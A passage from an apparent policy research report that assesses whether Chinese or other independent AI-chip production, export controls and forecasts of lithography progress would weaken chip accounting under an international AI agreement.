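where λᵤ is the distance over which the magnets repeat, γ is the electrons' energy relative to their energy at rest, and K measures the strength of the magnets. With magnets that repeat every 3 cm and K equal to 1, light of 13.5 nm requires electrons at about 660 million electronvolts. The physics is well established. FLASH, a research laser in Hamburg, has been producing extreme ultraviolet light since 2005.

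xLight still has to show that such a source can run almost continuously, at high average power, next to a fab. The company says one accelerator could supply several scanners with more light than they have today. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in a prototype. Success would make ASML's scanners faster, but since xLight intends to connect its source to them, it would leave the ASML chokepoint in place.

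Substrate, based in San Francisco, is trying to replace the whole scanner. It uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays with a shorter wavelength than EUV light. The company came out of secrecy in October 2025 with $100 million from investors. It published images of printed features about 12 nm across and said its resolution was comparable to that of the newest EUV machines. It planned to start production in 2028 at its own fabs in the United States instead of selling tools.

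The images are evidence that Substrate can print small patterns, but it hadn't yet presented a working chip, so its claims about cost, speed and mass production were unproven. X-rays are also hard to focus, and IBM spent years on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s without bringing it into mass production. If Substrate succeeded, ASML's sales records would no longer cover all leading-edge capacity, but the new fabs would be in the United States, where a coalition that included the US government could inspect them.

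### Supply by transfer

A state that can't build a supply chain might instead buy accelerators from China, or buy the equipment to make them.

Early attempts to export Ascend chips were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of them, but the government soon distanced itself from the project. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand quantities in the low thousands but had not completed any deals. Huawei's chairman has since said it can't meet demand at home. A shortage limits exports only while it lasts, though, and even then Beijing might send scarce chips to a partner for political reasons.

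Inspectors can easily account for accelerators that China exports if either China or the importing country reports the sale, because they would notice if the other left it out of its records. If both governments conceal the sale, inspectors would need a count of China's production to detect it.

Exported factories would be harder to deal with because they keep producing chips. If the 25 immersion scanners that China plans to have by the end of 2027 align well enough to process 32,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, each would process about 1,280. At 50 good dies per wafer, one exported scanner could supply enough dies for about 380,000 two-die accelerators a year, before packaging losses. For now, Chinese fabs want all 25 scanners, and a buyer would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China lacks.

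A purchased production line is still hard to get working. Rapidus had a modern scanner, billions of dollars and IBM's help, yet it was reportedly still struggling with SRAM more than three years after breaking ground. A buyer of a Chinese line might do better, because SMIC's process already works in volume production, which IBM's had never done. But the buyer would need hundreds of experienced engineers, spare parts and a steady supply of chemicals. For years, China would probably know more about the fab's output than anyone else outside the host country, so inspectors would want China's delivery and service records.

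### Capacity and motive

Among the states considered here, those that most want to avoid outside control are the least able to make their own AI chips. Russia has a strong motive to reject a coalition that already sanctions it, but no realistic way to make modern accelerators. India might object to a treaty that gave established producers special rights, as it did when it refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its main project stops at 28 nm. The Gulf states have the money and want more computing capacity, but open defiance could cut them off from the American chips their data centres depend on.

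Japan, South Korea and the EU have much more capacity and less reason to stay outside. They rely on one another for machines, memory and materials, and on the United States for accelerator designs and military protection. Those ties could weaken over a decade or more. If they did, Japan would be best placed to make chips alone, at least with DUV lithography.

The United States is the hardest case because it has more of the supply chain than any other state, except perhaps South Korea, and as the leader in AI it might refuse limits that others wanted. The Netherlands and South Korea could respond by withholding lithography scanners and memory, but the United States could withhold light sources, design software and accelerators. Such a dispute would break up the coalition before any state had built an independent supply chain. China is the only state that already makes accelerators in quantity,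 has its own lithography programme and has a clear reason to distrust a coalition led by the United States.

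## Policy evidence: whether export controls slow or speed independent production

Since 2019, the United States and its allies have refused to sell China some of the machines it needs to make advanced chips. A coalition enforcing an AI agreement would probably threaten to do the same. The threat is useful if such refusals delay a second supply chain, but carrying it out could undermine chip accounting if they give China a reason to build one sooner.

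### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The restriction on exporting EUV scanners to China is one of the oldest controls and has the clearest effect. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep the scanners out of China. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Gregory Allen, CSIS, 2025) cites industry sources who said ASML was still poised to ship EUV tools to China in early 2020. SMIC planned to develop its EUV process with European research laboratories. The United States also cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

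In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them. The chip rule set limits on processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and legally sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800, until new rules stopped these sales in October 2023. Also in 2023, the Netherlands began requiring licences for some immersion DUV scanners. In December 2024 the United States banned sales of advanced HBM to China and restricted more Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers.

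US policy on selling Nvidia's chips to China has changed direction several times. The government effectively banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In January 2026 it began licensing the much more powerful H200. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026, just after the government restricted exports to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

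The largest pending change is the MATCH Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to adopt controls comparable to American ones (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to restrict their companies' equipment. The bill covers immersion DUV scanners, along with repairs and software updates for machines that designated Chinese fabs already own. In late November its sponsors expected Congress to include it in the annual defence bill, while the Dutch foreign minister said his government was trying to stop it.

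### Why both claims can be true

The argument that export controls slow independent production is that a fab makes fewer chips if it can't buy or repair the machines it needs. The controls don't have to stop every sale or repair to have this effect. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls' goal as making competition so expensive that improvised supplies of chips are no longer enough.

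The argument that export controls speed up independent production is that they create demand for Chinese chipmaking tools. Chinese fabs used to avoid these tools because foreign ones were better, so Chinese toolmakers had few chances to test and improve their machines in real production. Banning the foreign tools guarantees the toolmakers customers and gives the state a stronger reason to subsidise them.

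Controls can therefore reduce output now and raise it later. Suppose that a country without controls would make 1 million accelerators in the first year and increase its output by 20 percent a year. With controls it makes only 400,000, but extra investment raises the growth rate to 40 percent. Annual output is the same in both cases after t years, when

0.4 × 1.4ᵗ = 1.0 × 1.2ᵗ

which gives t ≈ 6 years. The total number of chips made takes until the tenth year to catch up. These growth rates are invented, but they show why evidence from the first few years can't settle the argument.

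Controls could also make the later output harder to count, because more of it would come from domestic machines that don't appear in foreign suppliers' records.

### What Chinese fabs bought

Chinese companies responded to the controls by buying more foreign equipment. The House Select Committee found that they spent $38 billion with major foreign toolmakers in 2024, and that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) attributes much of the surge to buyers who expected the US government to close gaps in the rules.

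The gaps were large because many restrictions applied to particular fabs rather than the whole country. Patel and colleagues describe two neighbouring SMIC buildings with an automated track that carries wafers between them. One building was under US restrictions, and the other could import most tools because it officially made only older chips. Allen's sources said two other companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment for making chips less advanced than 14 nm, then sold some of it to SMIC's 7 nm fab in a deal completed in early 2025.

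These purchases weaken the simple version of both claims. The controls caused less delay than the written rules suggest, because fabs had bought machines in advance or found other ways to get them. The fabs also kept choosing foreign machines when they could, so Chinese toolmakers didn't get the whole domestic market. Both effects may change as stocks run down. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

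### SMIC's yield and output

The best evidence of delay comes from SMIC's 7 nm-class production. Allen reported in early 2025 that SMIC had enough scanners but was short of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and metrology. His sources said only about 20 percent of the Ascend 910B dies SMIC made were fully functional. For a 6.66 cm² die, that yield implies about 0.24 fatal defects per cm².

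TSMC did much better at a similar stage. Allen gives a yield of about 41.5 percent for Nvidia's GPUs when they moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. If this refers to the A100, whose die measured 8.26 cm², TSMC had about 0.11 defects per cm². TSMC made the A100 with DUV, so SMIC's lack of EUV can't explain the difference. SMIC's missing inspection tools probably explain part of it, as does its lack of experience, since a fab that processes fewer wafers learns more slowly. The Financial Times reported a 40 percent yield at SMIC, which would close most of the gap, but Allen's sources said that figure was wrong.

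SMIC's expansion also seems to have fallen behind schedule. Allen put its 7 nm output at 20,000 wafers a month and said the company expected to reach 50,000 by the end of 2025. Nikkei's later estimate for all of China was below 20,000 in February 2026. However, SMIC's plan may have been unrealistic even without controls, and the two sources may not count the same thing.

National production figures are weaker evidence that export controls cause delay. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* notes that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 percent in 2022, but the main controls began that October, so they can't explain most of the year's decline.

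### Domestic tools and public money

The same CSIS article provides the best figures for acceleration. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied only 10 to 15 percent of China's chipmaking equipment, despite state support since 2014. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, and it reached 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition. The article's before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the controls from the effects of subsidies or improvements in Chinese tools. According to the article, the gains probably came mostly from fabs making older chips.

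American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) goes further, arguing that without the controls, leading Chinese fabs would have remained reluctant to use domestic tools. It also expects every new fab to be able to meet half its tool needs domestically by 2028. The counterfactual is the author's judgement, based partly on conversations with people in the industry, but YMTC's experience gives it some support. The company lost access to American tools and servicing in 2022 and has continued to make flash memory, although flash memory depends less on advanced lithography than AI processors do.

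China wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, so it is hard to argue that the controls provoked the whole effort. Its industrial plans of 2014 and 2015 set a target of meeting 70 percent of domestic chip demand by the end of 2025. It reached about 30 percent, despite an estimated $150 billion of public funding. An American Affairs article disputes the view that China has always aggressively pursued self-reliance in chips. Both accounts could be right if officials wanted domestic tools but the companies running fabs didn't. In that case, the controls would have mainly changed what the companies were willing to buy.

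Public funding also grew before the controls of 2022. China's main state chip fund had about 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in its third in 2024. The increase after the controls was larger than the one before, but some increase was likely anyway. American Affairs reports that corruption scandals have made officials slow to spend the latest money, so companies have received less help so far than the fund's size suggests.

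Selling tools to China can also help Chinese toolmakers catch up. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs place domestic machines beside foreign ones and run the same experiments on both, using the foreign machine's results to calibrate the domestic one. If this is common, China would not stay dependent on imports even without controls, because its toolmakers would have better machines to copy, though fewer customers.

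### Studies with a comparison group

The most careful causal evidence comes from an older rule, the 2007 US restrictions on goods that China's military could use. The US government first proposed to control 77 categories of goods, then dropped 18 of them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after 2007.

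In this case, the export controls reduced access and increased research at the same time. Among firms that had relied on the controlled goods, total imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55 percent of the earlier average, while research spending rose by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

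Patent applications don't show that the firms made working replacements for what they had lost. Most of the goods were also probably easier to make than an EUV scanner. The comparison is imperfect too, because officials chose which goods to drop partly by their military importance.

*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* compared firms affected by the Entity List, the US list of organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to, with other firms before and after the restrictions. The affected firms' research spending relative to their size or sales rose by about 17 percent in the following year, partly because of government subsidies, but the effect on innovation was small or negative. Higher research spending alone is therefore not good evidence that independent production is getting closer.

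The guaranteed market may also be smaller than it sounds. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) modelled a hypothetical end to all chip trade between the United States and China. In the model, American companies lost about $77 billion of sales in the first year, but companies in mainland China gained only $9 billion. Most of the rest went to South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan. The model covers sales rather than technical progress, and Chinese companies would gain more if those other suppliers joined the controls.

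### ASML's case against the MATCH Act

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has a large financial interest in this argument. Zhang reports that China accounted for 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. According to IO+, Dassen estimated that a complete servicing ban would reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

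His argument may still be right. Aishengna, the company now making Chinese immersion scanners, was founded in 2023, the year the Dutch controls on DUV began. But Shanghai Micro Electronics had been working on scanners since 2002, so at least some of this competition would have come without the controls.

The House Select Committee replies that controls work when governments apply them early and to the whole country. It points out that China still can't make 5 nm chips at scale after seven years without EUV, whereas looser rules on DUV let it buy the machines for 7 nm. The committee is campaigning for the bill, and its comparison is somewhat unfair because EUV is much harder to copy than DUV. Still, the EUV controls plausibly slowed China. If ASML had shipped its machines in 2020, SMIC would probably have had years of practice with them by now. As it is, the Shenzhen prototype has yet to make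 a working chip.

A servicing ban would affect production sooner than a ban on new sales. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance. But the fabs wouldn't necessarily stop. The committee cites a Financial Times report that some had used second-hand parts and independent engineers to upgrade older ASML scanners well enough to keep making 7 nm chips.

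The ban would also make chip accounting harder. ASML engineers who service a scanner can see where it is and how heavily the fab uses it. If they left, a coalition would know less about the output of the fabs it most wants to count. American inspections are not a good substitute, because they need Chinese permission, can take months to arrange and happen under escort.

### Whether selling finished chips reduces China's drive to build its own

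Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument about finished chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling an interviewer in April that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. He also argued that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia had a lot to gain from selling to China, having reported $17 billion of revenue from Chinese customers in its fiscal year 2025.

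There is some truth in the argument. Chinese developers generally prefer Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, and developers who stay with CUDA aren't helping to improve Huawei's alternative. Allen notes that when the A800 and H800 were legal, they were good enough that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling.

But Beijing's decisions matter more than developers' preferences. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the January rule would let China buy almost 1 million H200s. It also cites reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer purchased a minimum share of Chinese chips. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received only about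 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher quoted in *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), said China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped sending them.

Earlier sales don't seem to have reduced investment either. In 2024 Nvidia reportedly shipped 1 million H20s to China, and Huawei still spent billions of dollars on chipmaking equipment, though it might have invested even more without competition from the H20. Tang and Tran conclude that H200s would ease China's shortage of computing power without changing its plan to replace American technology. Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better."

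Huang's argument is even weaker while Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, because an imported H200 then rarely takes a sale from Huawei. Imports would hurt Huawei more once it had chips to spare, but by then Beijing would need imports less and could block them again. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei to widen and argues for keeping the controls.

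Imported chips are easier to count than chips made in China, because Nvidia and TSMC have records of them. Selling H200s would therefore increase China's computing capacity without adding to its unmonitored supply. But there is little evidence that it would persuade China to build fewer fabs.

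## Forecasts: when independent supply is expected

Neither export controls nor sales of finished chips seem likely to stop China from trying to build its own supply chain, so anyone drafting an agreement needs to know how long building one will take. Published forecasts for Chinese EUV lithography range from 2028 to about 2041, largely because forecasters are predicting different events.

### EUV scanners

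The earliest date, 2028, is the Chinese government's target for working chips from the Shenzhen prototype. People close to the project expect 2030. The latest estimate comes from Frank Rohmund, who leads Zeiss's semiconductor division and in September 2026 called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" for China to develop EUV machines (Kyriasoglou and Engle, *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*). UBS analysts wrote the same week that China was probably at least a decade away.

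These dates are compatible. The Chinese target is for any working chip, while Rohmund probably meant a machine that chipmakers could use in production, since the prototype was already public when he spoke. His 15 years end in 2041, the date ASML's history also suggests if China makes its first chips in 2030.

Being 15 years behind is also different from needing another 15 years. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* quotes Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, saying that the EUV export ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Chipmakers first sold products made with EUV in 2019, so that lag would put equivalent Chinese products between 2029 and 2034. Rohmund instead counts 15 years forward from 2026, but the headline on Kyriasoglou and Engle's article presents his estimate as a lag.

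Some forecasts don't specify the type of machine. Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* quotes Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, who expects domestic lithography equipment to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. That timeline is plausible for immersion DUV scanners but very optimistic for EUV. The startup Langdao promises a commercial product in three to five years, but that product is only a light source, so the promise doesn't contradict the experts cited by Jo, who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade.

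ASML has commercial reasons to tell investors that Chinese competition is distant and to warn governments that tighter controls would bring it closer. Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools* reports that in May 2026 Fouquet compared China under tighter controls to someone in a desert who has to grow a garden to survive. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026) reports that in October he told investors the likelihood of major competition from China was "still pretty low". Both statements can be true, because a more motivated China could still have a long way to go. Rohmund knows better than almost anyone how hard the mirrors are to make, but he acknowledged that China's progress is hard to quantify.

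### Accelerator output and parity with Nvidia

Forecasts of accelerator output cover shorter periods, so some can already be checked against later estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is halfway between the median and aggressive scenarios that McGuire published in December 2025. McGuire also expected Huawei to have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved up the training version of that chip by three quarters, so this forecast may prove too pessimistic if the chip arrives on time.

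McGuire estimates that 2028 or 2029 is the earliest China could produce the computing capacity of 3 million H200s in a single year. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so that is roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. From that level, output would have to grow about 85 percent a year to reach 3 million in 2028, or about 50 percent a year to reach it in 2029.

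Parity with Nvidia is much further away. McGuire expects Huawei's output of computing capacity to fall to between 1 and 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027. Epoch's estimates for 2026 put Nvidia ahead by a factor of 26. If Nvidia doubled its output every year and Huawei tripled its own, the time to parity would be

ln(26) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 8 years

or about 2034. Those growth rates are invented, and McGuire expects the gap to widen. A forecast that China will soon make millions of accelerators is therefore consistent with a forecast that it won't catch Nvidia for a decade or more.

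### The record of earlier forecasts

Chinese targets for self-sufficiency and new machines have usually been too optimistic. China achieved less than half of the chip self-sufficiency target in its Made in China 2025 plan. In 2020 Chinese media reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics would deliver a 28 nm-class immersion scanner by the end of 2021. By 2023 the reported date had slipped to the end of that year. Aishengna began making such scanners in 2026, about five years after the first promised date. Ahn Jin-ho, the EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that an earlier Chinese claim to have built a scanner using 193 nm light had also drawn attention, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

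Outsiders have, by contrast, underestimated what Chinese companies could do with imported machines. In August 2023, less than a year after the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm-class processor from SMIC. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress that she was upset by the news but had no evidence that China could make such chips in large numbers. The surprise was partly avoidable, because TechInsights had found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. The Commerce Department's estimate of Chinese AI chip production in 2025 was probably also too low.

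Analysts who track equipment and parts have a mixed record. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025, and later evidence does suggest that memory became the tighter limit. But they expected the imported memory to run out in 2025, and it seems to have lasted well into 2026.

It is too early to judge the forecasts about Chinese EUV. In April 2025 Fouquet said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The Shenzhen prototype was already complete by then, and Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* treats it as a sign that China may be closer than people believed. But the prototype has made no working chips, so it doesn't prove Fouquet wrong. He also points out that the industry has been discussing a Chinese competitor for 25 years, but this is weak evidence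 about the future because most of those years came before the six-year government push that produced the prototype.

New Chinese machines have arrived later than promised, while production on foreign machines has exceeded outsiders' expectations. If the 2028 target for EUV chips were delayed as long as the 28 nm scanner was, the first working chips would appear in 2033. This estimate is based on a single case, but it is more realistic than the official date.

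### What verification proposals assume

Koopmanschap and Barten write that the concentrated supply chain is "unlikely to disperse in the coming years". They give no date or probability and argue only from today's concentration. For the best chips, their claim fits most of the forecasts above. It is less reassuring for an agreement with a low limit on training.

Four proposals in their comparison set a strict limit on training runs, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 30 percent of their 16-bit peak, about 860 Ascend 950s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Making that many chips would take the dies from only about 35 wafers, before packaging losses. Reaching 10²⁷ operations in the same time would take about 860,000 chips, or 80 percent of Epoch's estimate for Ascend 950 production in 2026.

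Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, involves a US–China agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction, so 2040 is not a forecast about chips. According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the plan assumes ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible. The summary seems to combine two separate estimates from the post it summarises, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

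Plan A expects the two governments to find 98.5 percent of the chips that exist when the agreement begins. It calculates that a secret project using the 1.5 percent that a state had hidden would need "somewhere north of a decade" to build a decisively powerful AI. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on as little hardware as a university has. Partly for this reason, Astral Codex Ten suggests completing the plan before "a few decades" have passed.

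The decade-long estimate depends mainly on how little computing capacity the secret project would have. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently a member of the team, estimates that capacity at about a thirtieth of what the leading AI companies had before the agreement. The commenter gives such a project about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040, and the agreement about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or seriously weakening by then.

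Neither estimate is a forecast of when independent chip supply will arrive. Plan A already counts Huawei among the chip designers and SMIC among the manufacturers, and has inspectors in their factories. It therefore relies on China's continued consent, not on China being unable to make chips. An undeclared factory would make the decade much shorter. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden supply equal to Huawei's estimated 2026 output would add 880,000 in one year, nearly tripling the project's capacity. If the agreement collapsed instead, how far China could expand would depend on the fabs it had built in the meantime.

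### Whether AI could speed up the work

Engineers could use AI for much of the remaining work on a Chinese supply chain. It could help them write control software, simulate tin plasma, design masks and trace defects in inspection images. The time saved depends on how much of the programme consists of this kind of work. If design and analysis make up a fraction d of the original time T₀, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the new time is

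T = T₀ × (1 − d + d ÷ s)

ASML's first prototype scanners preceded commercial products by 13 years. Suppose that 40 percent of that time was design and analysis, and that AI made it five times as fast:

13 × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5) ≈ 8.8 years

This would bring volume production forward from 2038 to about 2034, counting from the Shenzhen prototype in early 2025. Even if design and analysis took no time, the other work would take 7.8 years. AI could save more time than the formula gives if better analysis also let engineers run fewer experiments.

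Learning to improve yield is harder to speed up because engineers need results from real wafers, and an advanced wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a fab. If each round of changes removed 15 percent of fatal defects, halving the defect density would take a little over four rounds, or about 13 months. If AI helped engineers choose better changes and each round removed 30 percent, it would take about two rounds, or six months. Fabs can get some results sooner by running only part of the process, but they can't measure final yield until the wafers are finished.

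Factories also take time to build, even for companies that already have a working design. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. The company is trying to build perhaps a dozen more EUV machines than the 110 it had planned for 2028, partly by shortening assembly times, but the first phase of its new Eindhoven site isn't due to open until 2029. China would still have to equip an optics plant with extremely precise polishing, coating and measuring machines, and train people to use them, even if it can construct buildings faster than the Netherlands.

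AI would help China reach a fixed level of production sooner, but it won't necessarily help China catch up with ASML and TSMC, which can use AI to advance too.

Very fast AI progress might make the spread of chip manufacturing less important. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policies for building fabs affect the next decade rather than the years before 2028. If AI advances quickly enough, the location of the relevant chips is already settled. But an agreement that slowed AI down would have to last into the years when a second supply chain becomes more likely. In Plan A's scenario, AI also drives double-digit and even triple-digit annual economic growth in the 2030s, which would make ASML's history a poor guide to how quickly anyone could build a factory.

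### Milestones to watch

The dates for volume production with EUV include an estimate of 2033, which assumes that China accepts machines much slower than ASML's.

| Milestone | Range of forecasts | Observation that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial 7 nm production on Chinese DUV scanners | 2028–2030 if Xiang meant these machines; mid-2030s in AI Futures' lithography forecast | Earlier if SMIC reorders Aishengna's scanners and uses them for its densest layers; later if they stay on 28 nm work |
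| Commercial EUV light source | 2029–2031 (Langdao) | Earlier if outsiders measure 250 watts or more at the intermediate focus |
| Working chip from a Chinese EUV scanner | 2028 (government); 2030 (project insiders); 2033 if it slips like the 28 nm scanner | Earlier if a complete scanner prints a pattern in resist soon; later if none has done so by the end of 2027 |
| Volume production with Chinese EUV scanners | 2033 with slow machines; 2036 or later (UBS); about 2041 (Rohmund) | Earlier if China produces many matching sets of mirrors and one fab runs several scanners |
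| 3 million H100-equivalents a year made in China | 2028 or 2029 at the earliest (McGuire) | Earlier if CXMT's HBM3E yield rises from 20–30 percent towards SK Hynix's 70 |
| Parity with Nvidia in computing capacity made per year | No date; Huawei at 1–2 percent in 2027 (McGuire) | Closer if Huawei's output rises relative to Nvidia's for several years in a row |
| Dangerous AI trained on hardware too small to track | Possibly within a few decades (Astral Codex Ten) | Earlier if the computing needed to match a leading model falls sharply |

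## Quantitative models: chip accounting with a second supply chain

China already makes almost 1 million H100-equivalents a year, so an agreement might have to cover a second supply chain long before China builds a working EUV scanner. Whether chip accounting could work in that case depends on how large the errors in the balance are relative to the number of chips a state might try to hide.

### How many AI chips there are

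The world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI is almost certainly a figure in H100-equivalents, not chips. The two units are easy to confuse because their world totals are close. A sales table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026 adds up to about 20.7 million accelerators, or 18.1 million H100-equivalents. The difference is much larger for China. Huawei's Ascends and the models Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers come to about 3.0 million accelerators but only 1.09 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million chips to China, so inspectors there would have almost three times as many to find as the two estimate.

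Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch later lowered its figures for Amazon's chips, and its revised table implies that about 12.2 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025. Growth of 2.6-fold would bring the total to about 32 million by mid-2026.

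Even a perfect count in H100-equivalents would leave out some of what chips can do, because the unit measures only peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, but in Epoch's model it can serve eight times as many AI agents as an H200, which counts as one. An agreement that limited how many agents a company could run would need a different unit.

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of this capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents. Auditors could therefore cover most of the world's stock from five sets of purchase records. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories among the owners of the more scattered remainder.

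Purchase records don't show where the chips are, since American companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 its survey of sites covered 44 percent of global AI computing capacity, up from the 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

The delay between sale and installation creates another gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts sales through the end of 2025 at 20 million H100-equivalents, but capacity in operation at about 16 million, assuming that chips take three months to install. If inspectors had compared factory records with working data centres then, a fifth of the world's stock would have seemed missing.

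Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million that Epoch hadn't linked to a named company, leaving on the order of a million. They treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But bookkeeping mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent.

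### A small percentage of a large stock

A 5 percent error on 20.2 million is about 1 million, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. At the 2026 level of 32 million, the same percentage is 1.6 million.

The danger from a hidden cluster depends on what it can train, and that doesn't shrink when other people buy more chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 30 percent of its 16-bit peak could do more than ten times the arithmetic estimated for training GPT-4. Inspectors would need a total accurate to about 0.3 percent to notice 100,000 chips missing from 32 million.

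### Four years of an independent producer

Suppose a producer outside the coalition makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and outsiders can estimate each year's output to within 25 percent, or 250,000, with 90 percent confidence. That is about as precise as Epoch AI can be about a company that publishes some of its own figures, such as OpenAI, which discloses its power capacity. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025, roughly 27 percent either side of the central estimate.

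After four years the producer has made about 4 million. If each year's error is independent of the others, some of the overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the total uncertainty is

√(250,000² + 250,000² + 250,000² + 250,000²) = 250,000 × √4 = 500,000

If all four errors run the same way, nothing cancels:

4 × 250,000 = 1,000,000

Between these extremes, with a correlation of ρ between any two years, the uncertainty after n years is

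250,000 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For four years and a correlation of 0.5, that gives about 790,000.

The higher end is more realistic because analysts usually estimate output with the same method every year. An analyst who assumes 50 good dies per wafer when the fab gets 60 will underestimate output every year. Epoch handled a similar problem in its work on smuggling. It split 2025 into three periods and gave all three a shared error, because treating them as independent would have made the yearly total look too certain.

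When output grows, errors in the yearly estimates cancel out less, because the latest year outweighs each earlier one. If output started at 1 million and rose by 50 percent a year, the four-year total would be about 8.1 million. The uncertainty would be 1.1 million if the errors were independent and 2 million if they all ran in the same direction.

An uncertainty of 500,000 H100-equivalents is five times the size of a hidden cluster of 100,000, and an uncertainty of 1 million is ten times its size. Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest states. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and inspectors raise an alarm only when more than 500,000 H100-equivalents seem to be missing. An honest state would trigger an alarm 5 percent of the time and a state hiding 100,000 about 9 percent of the time, so inspectors could barely tell them apart.

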